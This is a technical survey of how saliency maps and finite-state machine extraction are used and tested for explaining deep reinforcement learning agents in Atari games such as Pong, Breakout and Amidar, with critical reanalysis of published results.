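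Hiding part of the screen can change an agent's action values without changing the action it chooses. Suppose an agent playing Pong has values of 2.0 for "up", 1.5 for "stay" and 1.0 for "down", so it moves up. If hiding the score display lowers all three values by 1, the agent still moves up. If hiding the ball lowers only the value of "up" by 1, the agent switches to "stay".

| | Up | Stay | Down | Half the sum of squared changes | Drop in "up" | SARFA |
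|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | | | |
| Score display hidden | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ball hidden | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.38 |

Greydanus and colleagues' formula assigns the score display three times the importance of the ball, even though only the ball affected the agent's choice. A method that measures only the drop in the chosen action's value can't distinguish the two.

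SARFA first applies a softmax to the values. The result $P(s,\hat a)$ measures how good the chosen action $\hat a$ looks in comparison with the others in situation $s$. If $s'$ is the altered situation, then

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a).$$

This is zero for the score display and about 0.23 for the ball. The second part checks whether the change also disturbed the ranking of the remaining actions. Puri and colleagues apply a softmax to those actions alone, before and after, and measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

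$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Hiding the ball leaves "stay" and "down" as they were, so $K = 1$ and $S$ is about 0.38.

The second correction is debatable. If hiding a region makes another action so attractive that the agent switches to it, the region was a cause of the original choice under the interventional notion of cause. Yet the formula lowers the region's score if the ranking of the other actions has changed too.

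The measured evidence for SARFA comes from chess, where forty players tried fifteen puzzles, some with a saliency map and some without. They solved 72.4 per cent with SARFA's maps, 56.7 per cent with no map and 40.8 per cent with maps made by the older squared-change formula, which suggests that an unfocused map can be worse than none. For Atari, Puri and colleagues compared example images from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, using the agents that Greydanus and colleagues had trained. SARFA's maps were more concentrated, but a concentrated map is not necessarily faithful to the network. SARFA changes how the outputs are compared but applies the same blur to the same frames, so it adds no information about time.

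### Testing whether a map depends on the network

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) made what they believed was the first computational comparison of the fidelity of such maps for reinforcement learning agents. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. These agents have no memory and receive a stack of four frames.

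The study compared five methods, including SARFA. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a plain square across the image and records how much the chosen action's value falls. Noise Sensitivity is the study's name for the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, applied to action values instead of logits. RISE covers the image with many random masks and gives each pixel the average output from the masks that left it visible. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, deletes them in different combinations and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the patches that remain.

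Huber and colleagues first ran a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2018. If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. They replaced the learned weights of the output layer with random numbers and drew the map again, then randomized the next layer down as well, and so on through the network. At each stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original, using 1,000 situations from each game.

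Most of the methods passed. Noise Sensitivity did badly at the first stage because randomizing the output layer barely changed its maps. That layer turns the network's earlier computations into a value for each action, so a map that hardly depends on it is a poor guide to why the agent chose one action over another.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues first replaced the blur with black circles, which made little difference. Scoring each region by its effect on the chosen action alone, as Occlusion Sensitivity does, made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. The fault was therefore in the original formula, which sums changes over all actions. The sum probably hides the output layer's learned weights because even a random output layer tends to turn a large change in its input into a large total change in its output. Huber and colleagues presented the result as the first computational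 evidence for Puri and colleagues' objection.

The check gives reason to distrust any explanation of a particular move that rests on the uncorrected formula. But it used deep Q-networks, so it doesn't prove that the original maps of the recurrent agents had the same fault. The check can expose a method that doesn't work, but a map can pass it by depending on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong things.

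### Insertion and deletion

Huber and colleagues measured fidelity with an insertion metric. They hid the whole image, then uncovered it a little at a time, starting with the pixels that the saliency map ranked highest. After each step they ran the network and recorded the output for the chosen action. If the map ranks pixels well, the output should recover early, so the area under the output curve should be large.

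In an invented example, a Breakout screen has four parts, and the output is 0 when all are hidden and 1 when all are visible. One map ranks them ball, paddle, bricks, score display. Revealing the parts in that order gives outputs of 0, 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1, and joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.75. Another map ranks the parts in reverse, which gives outputs of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 and an area of 0.25. The first map has higher fidelity by this measure.

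Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how fast the output falls. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* applies it to gradient and perturbation maps of a Breakout agent. Huber and colleagues left deletion out because it is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

They had to decide which output to measure. The value a deep Q-network gives to an action combines two things, how good the situation is and how good the action is compared with the alternatives. For the first they used the action's value $q(I,a)$, divided by its value on the full image. For the second they used the advantage, which is the action's value minus the average over all actions in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

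$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} q(I,a').$$

They also had to decide what to hide the image with, and tried both black and random noise. The average areas for the Ms. Pac-Man agent show how much these two decisions matter.

| Map | State value, black | Action choice, black | State value, noise | Action choice, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
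| Occlusion, grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion did best for the state value and SARFA for the choice of action, as long as the map's way of hiding parts of the image suited the test. Otherwise, both could do worse than a random map. The results were similar in Frostbite and less clear in Space Invaders, while versions of LIME did best on most measures in Breakout. Scores varied widely between situations.

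The Ms. Pac-Man maps are consistent with the distinction between estimating value and choosing an action. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods often did. The score helps show how well the game is going, but the player doesn't need it to decide where to turn.

They concluded that no method identifies, in general, which region mattered most for a decision. Each method addresses a narrower question, and researchers should decide which question they are asking before they choose a map. They also warned against adjusting a method's settings until its maps look reasonable. They had tried 4,918 combinations of settings and selected among them by insertion score, so the comparison shows each method close to its best on that measure.

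The curve for the state value always ends at 1, so an average area of 3.08 means that partly hidden screens often produced much higher values than the real one. A mostly black Ms. Pac-Man screen never occurs in the game, so the metric can give a map a high score for finding pixels that produce an extreme output on an unfamiliar image. Perturbation maps have the same weakness.

More recent work has not settled the ranking. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* still reports SARFA as one of the two best methods on the insertion metric. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network and was not among the five methods. It follows how the maps change during training and does not rank methods by fidelity. For image classifiers, *Learn to Rank* (2026)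 trains a method directly on deletion and insertion. A high score on those metrics is then less useful as independent evidence, because it partly reflects the training objective.

### What a good score leaves untested about time

A good insertion score means that the highlighted positions are enough to restore one output at one time step, given a particular way of hiding the rest. A deep Q-network's input at that time step includes four frames. The maps in this comparison have one score for each screen position, and the metric uncovers a position in all four frames together, so the insertion score does not show which frames matter. The metric uncovers 84 of the 7,056 positions at a time, or about 1.2 per cent.

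Such a map gives some information about timing when an object moves. The ball is in a different place in each of the four images, so a bright spot where it was 12 screen frames ago suggests that the oldest image matters. A paddle that has stayed still gives no such clue, because it is in the same place in all four. Even for the ball, a high score doesn't show that the order of the images matters. Testing that would require swapping the older images while keeping the newest fixed. Shi and colleagues later compared their own temporal method with maps of this kind.

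Some researchers use "fidelity" for a different measurement, which has a similar gap. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian et al., 2025) defines the fidelity of a simplified copy of an agent as the percentage of situations in which both choose the same action. One copy of a Ms. Pac-Man agent agreed with the original 82.9 per cent of the time but played badly, while a copy of a Road Runner agent agreed only 54.7 per cent of the time and played slightly better than the original. The percentage counts every disagreement equally, although in a game one wrong turn can lose the player a life and another may have no effect.

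Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) measure the use of history more directly in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*. They calculate how strongly an agent's outputs respond to a very small change in each observation so far, then average the observations' ages, weighted by the strength of the response. If the responses to observations zero, one and two steps old have strengths 5, 3 and 2, the temporal range is $(0 \times 5 + 1 \times 3 + 2 \times 2)/10 = 0.7$ steps. Unlike a map of the current frame, this number can distinguish an agent that relies on its memory from one that hardly uses it. It doesn't identify what the agent remembered, and because it is based on gradients, it measures only the effect of tiny changes, not of larger ones such as the ball coming from the other side of the screen.

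## Changing the game itself in Breakout and Amidar

Researchers who publish saliency maps usually go beyond pixels and make claims about the game, such as that an agent aims at a tunnel or keeps away from a ghost. Atrey and colleagues collected such claims, found that hardly anyone had tested them, and ran three tests of their own in which they changed the game and let it draw the new screen.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

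The survey started from 90 papers. Eleven of them used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these contained 46 separate claims. In every claim, a bright region is taken as something the agent is focusing on. Forty also explain the behaviour, but only three (7 per cent) come with a further experiment. Atrey and colleagues describe all 46 as claims about Atari games, though one in their list is about CarRacing. Seventeen of the claims come from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues and eight from the study by Greydanus and colleagues, so the 7 per cent may reflect the habits of a few research groups more than those of the field.

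In several of the untested claims, Yang and colleagues attribute an agent's behaviour to an event it expects. In Enduro, the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day. When 13 cars were left, part of the saliency moved from the road to the counter, and they wrote that the agent was celebrating in advance. They also wrote that it recognised dawn by the colour of the sky and got ready for the next race, and that their Frostbite agent focused on the igloo two jumps early to prepare for entering it. But the counter, the sky and the half-built igloo are all on the screen, and an agent that responds only to how they look now would produce the same maps.

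The three claims with experiments took little effort to check. Annasamy and Sycara suspected their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues thought their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

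Other claims are hard to test. Atrey and colleagues cite a claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and ask what observation could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something. They propose writing each claim in three parts: which objects are bright in the saliency map, what the network has therefore learned to represent, and what the agent does as a result. A researcher can then change the objects and see whether the rest of the claim holds.

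### Toybox

Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *ToyBox* that the Arcade Learning Environment gives access only to the screen and the console's raw memory, so anyone who wants to move a brick must first work out which bytes hold the bricks. They rewrote the games so that a researcher can pause play, export the game's state as readable data, edit it and resume from the edited version. An agent written for the usual Atari interface can play these versions without modification.

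The games are imitations because the original source code is not available. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) covers Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. To compare scores, Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both the original and the copy of each game. In Breakout and Amidar, the agents did about equally well on both versions, and the rankings were similar. Scores in Space Invaders were not comparable because Toybox has only its first level. Tosch and colleagues say that their Breakout has random elements, but Atrey and colleagues describe it as deterministic. This disagreement matters little for the Breakout test below, which compares maps of still frames.

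Atrey and colleagues sort changes to the screen into three classes. A distortion is a pixel intervention such as blurring. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game's state but leaves the concept under study intact. For example, a tunnel in Breakout is still a tunnel after the whole screen is reflected left to right. A fat-hand intervention, such as moving the player to a new position, changes the state and also disturbs the concept.

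The second and third classes depend on which concepts the researcher has in mind. Sliding the wall of bricks sideways preserves the fact that there is a tunnel but changes whether the tunnel is above the paddle. If the agent's policy depends on the second fact, the change is fat-hand. The experimenter cannot know this beforehand, because the experiment is meant to find out what the policy depends on.

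### A tunnel in a different place

All three tests used agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, at its default settings. The agents' networks have no memory. For each test, Atrey and colleagues drew three kinds of saliency map: the blur-based map from Greydanus and colleagues, a gradient map (which Atrey and colleagues call Jacobian), and an object saliency map, made by painting over a whole object in the background colour and measuring the change in the network's output.

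In one Breakout frame, a gap in the bricks was bright on the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues tested the natural explanation, that the agent had learned to recognise a partly built tunnel and steer the ball towards it. If so, the gap should stay bright wherever it is. When they slid the wall sideways by various distances, the gap became less bright as it moved left and brighter as it moved right. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so the agent might have been responding only to tunnels within reach. To check this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the maps still did not match the original. Reflecting the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, did not reproduce the pattern either.

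This rules out the tunnel itself, and the relative positions of tunnel, ball and paddle, as the source of the brightness. The tunnel's position on the screen made a large difference. Atrey and colleagues conclude that higher saliency after a tunnel forms does not show that the tunnel caused the increase. Greydanus and colleagues had relied on that kind of sequence to support their "tunneling mode".

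The test depends on the assumption that a network that has learned the concept "tunnel" will treat all tunnels alike, but training doesn't require this. Suppose an agent nearly always opens the wall near the right edge. The network would then probably learn the value of a gap on the right but little about gaps on the left. Blurring a gap on the right would change its output and blurring one on the left would not, so the first map should be bright at the gap and the second dark. Both maps would be correct, but the reader would be wrong to say that the agent "aims at tunnels", because that phrase also covers places the agent has never learned about.

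Agents like this seem to exist. Foley and colleagues tested tunnelling by measuring agents' behaviour, without using any maps. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and counted the steps until the agent hit it. They ran 30 trials per brick with two agents trained with PPO, another actor-critic algorithm. The median number of steps ranged from 17 for the quickest bricks to 400 for the slowest. Whatever the wall looked like, the agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side, and the one trained for 50 million tended to send it to the centre column. Foley and colleagues concluded that each agent was good at making only one tunnel.

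These agents did more than replay a sequence of moves. In a separate test, Foley and colleagues launched the ball at angles all round the circle, many of which the agents had probably never met. The better-trained agent cleared the level at least once from every angle except the horizontal, where the ball bounces between the side walls forever. So the agent followed the ball flexibly but tended to return it to the same spot. Someone watching it complete its usual tunnel could easily think it had planned to.

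The Breakout test uses saliency to measure the effect of moving the wall, a weakness that the behavioural test avoids. If the maps were erratic, the gap could brighten and fade for reasons unrelated to how the network treats tunnels, and the experiment would not reveal this. A direct test of the map would fill the gap with bricks in the game and compare the network's outputs before and after. If filling a bright gap had no effect on the output, the map would be wrong.

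*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* similarly objects that Atrey and colleagues relied on looking at saliency maps both to form their hypotheses and to check them. The objection is fair for Breakout but less so for Amidar, where the tests produced numerical results.

More recent evidence suggests that researchers can use saliency maps to predict which changes will hurt an agent if they compare maps across agents instead of interpreting just one. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment on Breakout with ten agents for each of four algorithms. By the end of training, the bricks had about 60 per cent of the total saliency in agents trained with DQN and a variant of it, and about 20 per cent in agents trained with A2C and PPO. Recolouring the bricks made the first group's scores collapse but left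 the second group's almost unchanged. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Recolouring is a distortion in the sense used above, so the result supports the claim that some agents depend on how the bricks look, but it does not show whether they aim at tunnels.

### Four false scores

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. This is odd because, under the game's rules, the best move doesn't depend on the score.

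They suggested that the agent might be using the score to guide its route. This would work in a deterministic game. If the agent always takes the same path, it always reaches a given score at the same point, so the network could learn which turn to take at each score. The score would also give an agent without memory a record of what it has done so far.

Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways so that it no longer reflected earlier play. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals, froze it at a value between 0 and 200 for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and reduced it by 1 to 20 at every step. They followed the first 1,000 steps of play and averaged over 50 samples.

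All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died early. The brightness of the score display in the saliency map followed nearly the same course as in the original game. The study calculated how far the reward and the saliency departed from the original at each step, then correlated the departures.

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blurring | Gradient |
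|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero at intervals | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number at intervals | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Frozen | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text describes the correlations for object saliency, 0.041 to 0.274, as statistically insignificant in all but one case. The appendix shows the opposite, with only the frozen score's correlation insignificant (p = 0.20) and the other three p-values below 0.001. The conclusion still holds, because even a weak relationship can produce a tiny p-value over 1,000 steps, and successive steps of a game are far from independent. The size of the correlation is more informative, and a value of 0.274 means that one measure accounts for about 7.5 per cent of the variation in the other. The results also call for caution because, after an early death, Atrey and colleagues held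 the reward at its last value and set the saliency to zero, which could itself create or hide some correlation.

The result shows that the score's brightness on the map can't be used to predict how well the agent will play when the score is wrong. It doesn't show that the map was inaccurate about the score, because the map was bright there and changing the score changed how the agent played, as we would expect from a faithful map.

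It is less clear whether the agent used the score as a clock. Atrey and colleagues single out the two changes that made the score jump about as degrading performance. An agent that used the score to choose its next turn should also have played badly with a frozen score, so the clock explanation looks doubtful, at least in its simple form. The sudden jumps may have disturbed the network for some other reason. A state intervention always produces a screen the game can draw, but ordinary play may never lead to that screen. A score of zero beside a half-completed board, for example, is as unfamiliar to the agent as many blurred images.

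### Enemies near and far

The third test checked the impression that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the saliency maps as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent has learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved bright enemies closer or further away at each step and measured the saliency again. If the impression was right, the correlations should be clearly negative.

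| Enemy | Object saliency, ordinary play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blurring, ordinary play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For object saliency, the effect of moving an enemy was close to zero in all five cases. The −0.298 reported for enemy 2 in ordinary play is almost certainly a misprint for −0.030. The p-value beside it is 0.35, and a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would give a far smaller one.

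Atrey and colleagues say they found no correlation with the other two kinds of map either, but their table for the blurring method shows one. In ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. The link mostly disappeared when the experimenters moved the enemies. Only enemy 1 kept a small effect in the expected direction (p = 0.01), and one such result among ten tests could well be chance. This is a better example than the one in the main text because it separates the two notions of cause. Distance helps to predict saliency on these maps, but changing the distance experimentally barely affects saliency, so something else must vary with distance in ordinary play. It could be the enemy's position on the board, since the tunnel's position mattered so much in Breakout.

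For the gradient maps, the slope, correlation and p-value after the move were all exactly zero for every enemy. A working regression can't give a p-value of zero with a slope of zero, so the measure probably failed to register anything, though Atrey and colleagues take the result as a sign that distance has no effect.

A near-zero correlation can also hide a real effect. An enemy might affect the agent's behavior only when it is a few pixels away and in the player's path. A straight line fitted through all distances and directions would then be almost flat, even though the agent reacted strongly in those cases.

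Experiments that move an enemy in Amidar have a more basic problem. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the original game that its enemies travel in fixed loops, probably stored as a list of positions. If an experimenter moves an enemy, it will jump back to its place in the loop at the next step. An agent that has learned the loops has no reason to respond to an out-of-place enemy, because no such enemy ever caught it in training.

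Tosch and colleagues tested this by changing how the enemies move. They took an A2C agent trained against enemies that followed fixed loops and set it against enemies that turned at random, bounced around the board or chased the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well at first, but only because it immediately used the game's limited supply of jumps to get past the enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly against every kind of enemy except those that followed fixed loops. They inferred that such agents had memorised the paths they saw in training and had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies. This inference is about what happened during training, which a map of a single frame would not show.

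### What Shi and colleagues objected to

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Shi and colleagues, whose own method produces related maps, called this conclusion contentious for two reasons.

Atrey and colleagues said that aspects of their testing method would carry over to recurrent agents, but that repeated interventions would not work well on them because such agents can memorise. When an experimenter changes the score at every step, a recurrent agent's response at step 50 reflects both the false score now on the screen and whatever its memory has kept of the previous 49. The experiment can still show that the false scores made a difference, but not which of them did. A single change to a paused game, as in the Breakout test, avoids this difficulty as long as the experimenter restores both the game and the memory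 vector before trying the next change. The difficulty limits where the tests apply, but it is no reason to accept an explanation that failed one.

The agents in these three tests were not recurrent, unlike those of Greydanus and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues say their choice of agent was arbitrary because they were evaluating methods of explanation. That is reasonable for a general warning, but it means they never tested the "tunneling mode" claim on the kind of agent it described.

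The other objection is that the tests check whether maps agree with human concepts, when the purpose of a map is to find the regions that the model relies on. This has some force for Breakout, where a position-specific network could have a perfectly accurate map and still fail the test. It has less force against the survey, because researchers chose to write the 40 explanations in terms of ghosts, igloos and tunnels, and a claim about tunnels has to be tested with tunnels. Atrey and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may divide up the world differently from the people who study it. The objection doesn't apply to the score experiment, which changed one region of the screen and measured the reward.

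Both sides can be right if they judge the map separately from the written interpretation of it. Shi and colleagues defend the map, while these experiments mostly undermined the interpretation.

### How far back the tests reach

The changes to the score in Amidar lasted up to 1,000 steps, but the agent had no memory, so an old false score could affect later moves only by changing the course of the game. The total reward combines these indirect effects with the score's direct effect on each choice, so it cannot show why the agent made any particular move.

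A researcher could test one such claim by pausing Amidar at a junction, drawing the same board with two different scores in all the frames the network receives, and comparing how likely the agent is to take each turn. A difference would show that the agent's choice depended on a record of its earlier points. But because that record is on the screen, the test would work equally well for an agent that had never seen the earlier part of the game.

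## Recurrent Atari agents that could do without the screen

In Amidar, the screen showed a record of earlier play, which an experimenter could change. A recurrent agent can keep such a record in its memory vector, a list of unlabeled numbers. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) describes a way to make these memories easier to study by converting each agent into a machine with a limited number of states. One of these machines played perfect Pong without memory, and another matched the Bowling score of the agent it was made from without using the screen.

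### Turning memory into a list of states

The agents receive one 80-by-80-pixel greyscale image at a time. Image-processing layers condense it into a list of features $f_t$, and a recurrent layer of 32 units maintains the memory vector $h_t$. Both contain continuous numbers, so an agent may never be in exactly the same state twice.

Koul and colleagues recorded the features and memory vectors during play and trained a small extra network, a quantised bottleneck network, on each. Its encoder $E$ compresses the input $x$, a rounding step turns every number in the result into −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder $D$ tries to rebuild the original:

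$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x))).$$

The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so its outputs rarely round to 0. Its replacement, $\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$, is flat there. Rounding also blocks the gradients that training needs, so the gradients were passed through as if the rounding step were absent.

They then inserted the two bottleneck networks into the agent, one where the features enter the recurrent layer and the other where the memory passes to the next step. The agent plays as before if both networks reconstruct their inputs accurately. When its play got worse, they trained the altered agent to match the original's action probabilities.

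Everything that passes through a bottleneck is now a string of −1s, 0s and 1s, so the agent can be written as a Moore machine. A Moore machine is a finite set of states, each with one action, plus a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and observation. Koul and colleagues filled in the table by running the altered agent and recording the transitions that occurred. They then used a standard algorithm to search for the smallest machine consistent with all of those transitions.

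The method was first tested on artificial tasks whose correct machine was known. In Amnesia, the current observation is enough to choose the best action. In Blind, the observations carry no useful information, so the agent has to count steps. Tracker requires both observations and counting. The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 runs.

### Pong without memory, Bowling without the screen

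The smallest Pong machine has three states and ten kinds of observation, and it wins 21–0. Each state stands for one of the agent's three actions. Each observation leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the machine acts on the current screen alone.

The Bowling machine has only one kind of observation, so nothing on the screen can change what it does. It plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop. It scores 60, the same as the original agent. Koul and colleagues note that this fixed pattern isn't obvious from watching the agent play. Their Freeway machine is even simpler, because it moves up at every step.

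The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations. The Breakout and Space Invaders machines also play noticeably worse than the agents they came from. The Breakout agent scored 773 and its best machine scored 423, partly because the machine failed to press the fire button after clearing the first wall of bricks. The bottleneck networks had reconstructed that rare situation badly, so the machine doesn't show what the agent does there.

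### Decision points and pruning

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that minimisation often merged situations that look quite different to a person, which can make even a small machine hard to interpret. They therefore went back to the full machines, with hundreds or thousands of states, and simplified only the diagrams. They drew a run of states with no branches as a single arrow, unrolled loops, merged parallel arrows between two states, and collapsed the stretches at the start and end of a game where actions have no effect.

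The states that remain are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. To find out which pixels make the difference there, Danesh and colleagues take two recorded images, $o_1$ and $o_2$, that lead to different branches. They pick out the bottleneck features on which the two images differ and divide each difference among the pixels with a technique called integrated gradients. If $f$ is the feature's value just before rounding and $S_i$ is the share of pixel $i$, then

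$$\sum_i S_i(o_1,o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2).$$

They call the resulting heat map differential attention. It compares two real screens, which is an improvement on blurring, but the calculation also uses blends of the two that could never appear in the game.

The maps often highlighted differences that seemed irrelevant to playing well. Danesh and colleagues suspected that many branches were unnecessary, and tested this with functional pruning. They removed one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and redirected the machine to the most used branch whenever it would have taken the missing one. If the score didn't fall by more than a set tolerance, they left the branch out. A machine that loses all its decision points plays a fixed sequence of actions, which makes it an open-loop policy.

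These are their results for the smaller of the two bottleneck sizes they tried in each task:

| Task | States | Kinds of observation | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 | 525 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 1,270 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 2,466 | 4 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 716 | 43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060 |
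| Pong | 383 | 369 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 2,233 | 46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 1,709 | 102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 38 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 |
| CartPole | 7 | 18 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 1,150 | 195 | 184 | 180.4 | 172.2 |

After pruning, none of the seven Atari machines had any decision points, and none scored lower. The result was the same with the larger bottlenecks and with stronger agents trained with another algorithm, R2D2. Two machines in the table had no decision points even before pruning, although Danesh and colleagues mention only Boxing in their text.

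The last three tasks are simple physics problems with some randomness, and in these the observations mattered. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pruned machine pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold and then pushes right. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, pruning left 184 of the 195 decision points. At one of these, at the start, the machine chooses which engine to fire based on how the craft is already moving.

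### Odd and even rounds in Pong

With the larger bottleneck, the simplified Pong machine has a single decision point, which it reaches once per round (one point of the game). There it enters one of three loops, each a long series of moves that ends in a shot the opponent can't return.

Danesh and colleagues compared screens that led to different loops and found them almost identical. Differential attention highlighted the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the loop the machine entered varied with this difference. They then used functional pruning to remove every loop but one, and the machine won every round with the loop that remained.

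The ball's position seems to have affected which loop the machine entered, but the machine didn't need that information to win. Someone who saw only the heat map could easily conclude that the agent was tracking the ball in order to hit it, as people have concluded from ordinary saliency maps of Pong.

This is also a rare case where a temporal causal claim about an Atari agent is specific enough to test. In the machine, the ball's position at the start of a round selects the series of moves for the rest of the round, so a move near the end can depend on a screen from much earlier. Danesh and colleagues inferred this from recorded screens. A direct test would be to start an odd round with the ball in its starting position for even rounds, and check whether the original agent switches to the other series.

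### What a fixed sequence proves

The pruning results show that a fixed sequence of actions was enough to achieve the agent's score in each of these games, but not that the original network ignored the screen.

In a deterministic game, recording the agent's moves is enough to find such a sequence, without a finite-state machine. As with the tracker and the replayer in the earlier Pong thought experiment, replaying those moves will earn the same score even if the agent used the screen at every step.

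Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic game has open-loop solutions, but argue that a network need not learn one and that theirs did not, since most of the unpruned machines responded to observations. They claim that the observations served no strategically useful purpose. That is true of the one game the agent always plays, but pruning also removes any ability the agent never used in that game. If a Pong agent would chase a ball that appeared in an unexpected place, pruning could delete this response without lowering the agent's score, because the ball never appears anywhere unexpected in the test.

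The number of decision points is also a poor measure of how much a network uses the screen. A state that occurs only once in a game has only one recorded successor, so it can't be a decision point even if the screen strongly affected the network at that moment. Many of the Atari states seem to occur only once. The Boxing machine has 1,274 states and 1,270 kinds of observation, so it looks more like a record of one match than a summary of a strategy. Danesh and colleagues report that the Ms. Pac-Man machine took most branches only once and made no transition more than four times in a game.

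### Why Pong supports two opposite readings

Koul and colleagues' Pong machine wins 21–0 using only the screen, and Danesh and colleagues' pruned machine gets the same score using only its memory. To see how one game can produce both machines, suppose a game lasts four steps, and at each step the screen is different and the agent has a different memory state.

| Step | Memory state | Screen | Action |
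|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | up |
| 2 | B | 2 | stay |
| 3 | C | 3 | up |
| 4 | D | 4 | down |

A rule that uses only the screen, moving up on screen 1, staying on screen 2, and so on, reproduces this game perfectly. A rule that uses only memory also does, by stepping through states A, B, C and D and making each state's move. The four memory states and four screens can be paired in 16 ways, but only four of those pairs occur in the game, so the recording doesn't show what the agent would do in state B with screen 3 showing.

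Before minimisation, one of Koul and colleagues' Pong machines had 373 states and 372 kinds of observation, or 138,756 combinations. Its table has entries only for combinations that occurred in play, so most of it is probably blank. The minimisation algorithm, published by Paull and Unger in 1959, was designed for incomplete tables and can treat the blanks in whatever way gives the fewest states. If nearly every screen in the game is distinct, the algorithm can produce a machine whose behaviour depends only on the screen and not on memory. This problem was less likely in the artificial tasks because they had only a handful of observations, which kept recurring.

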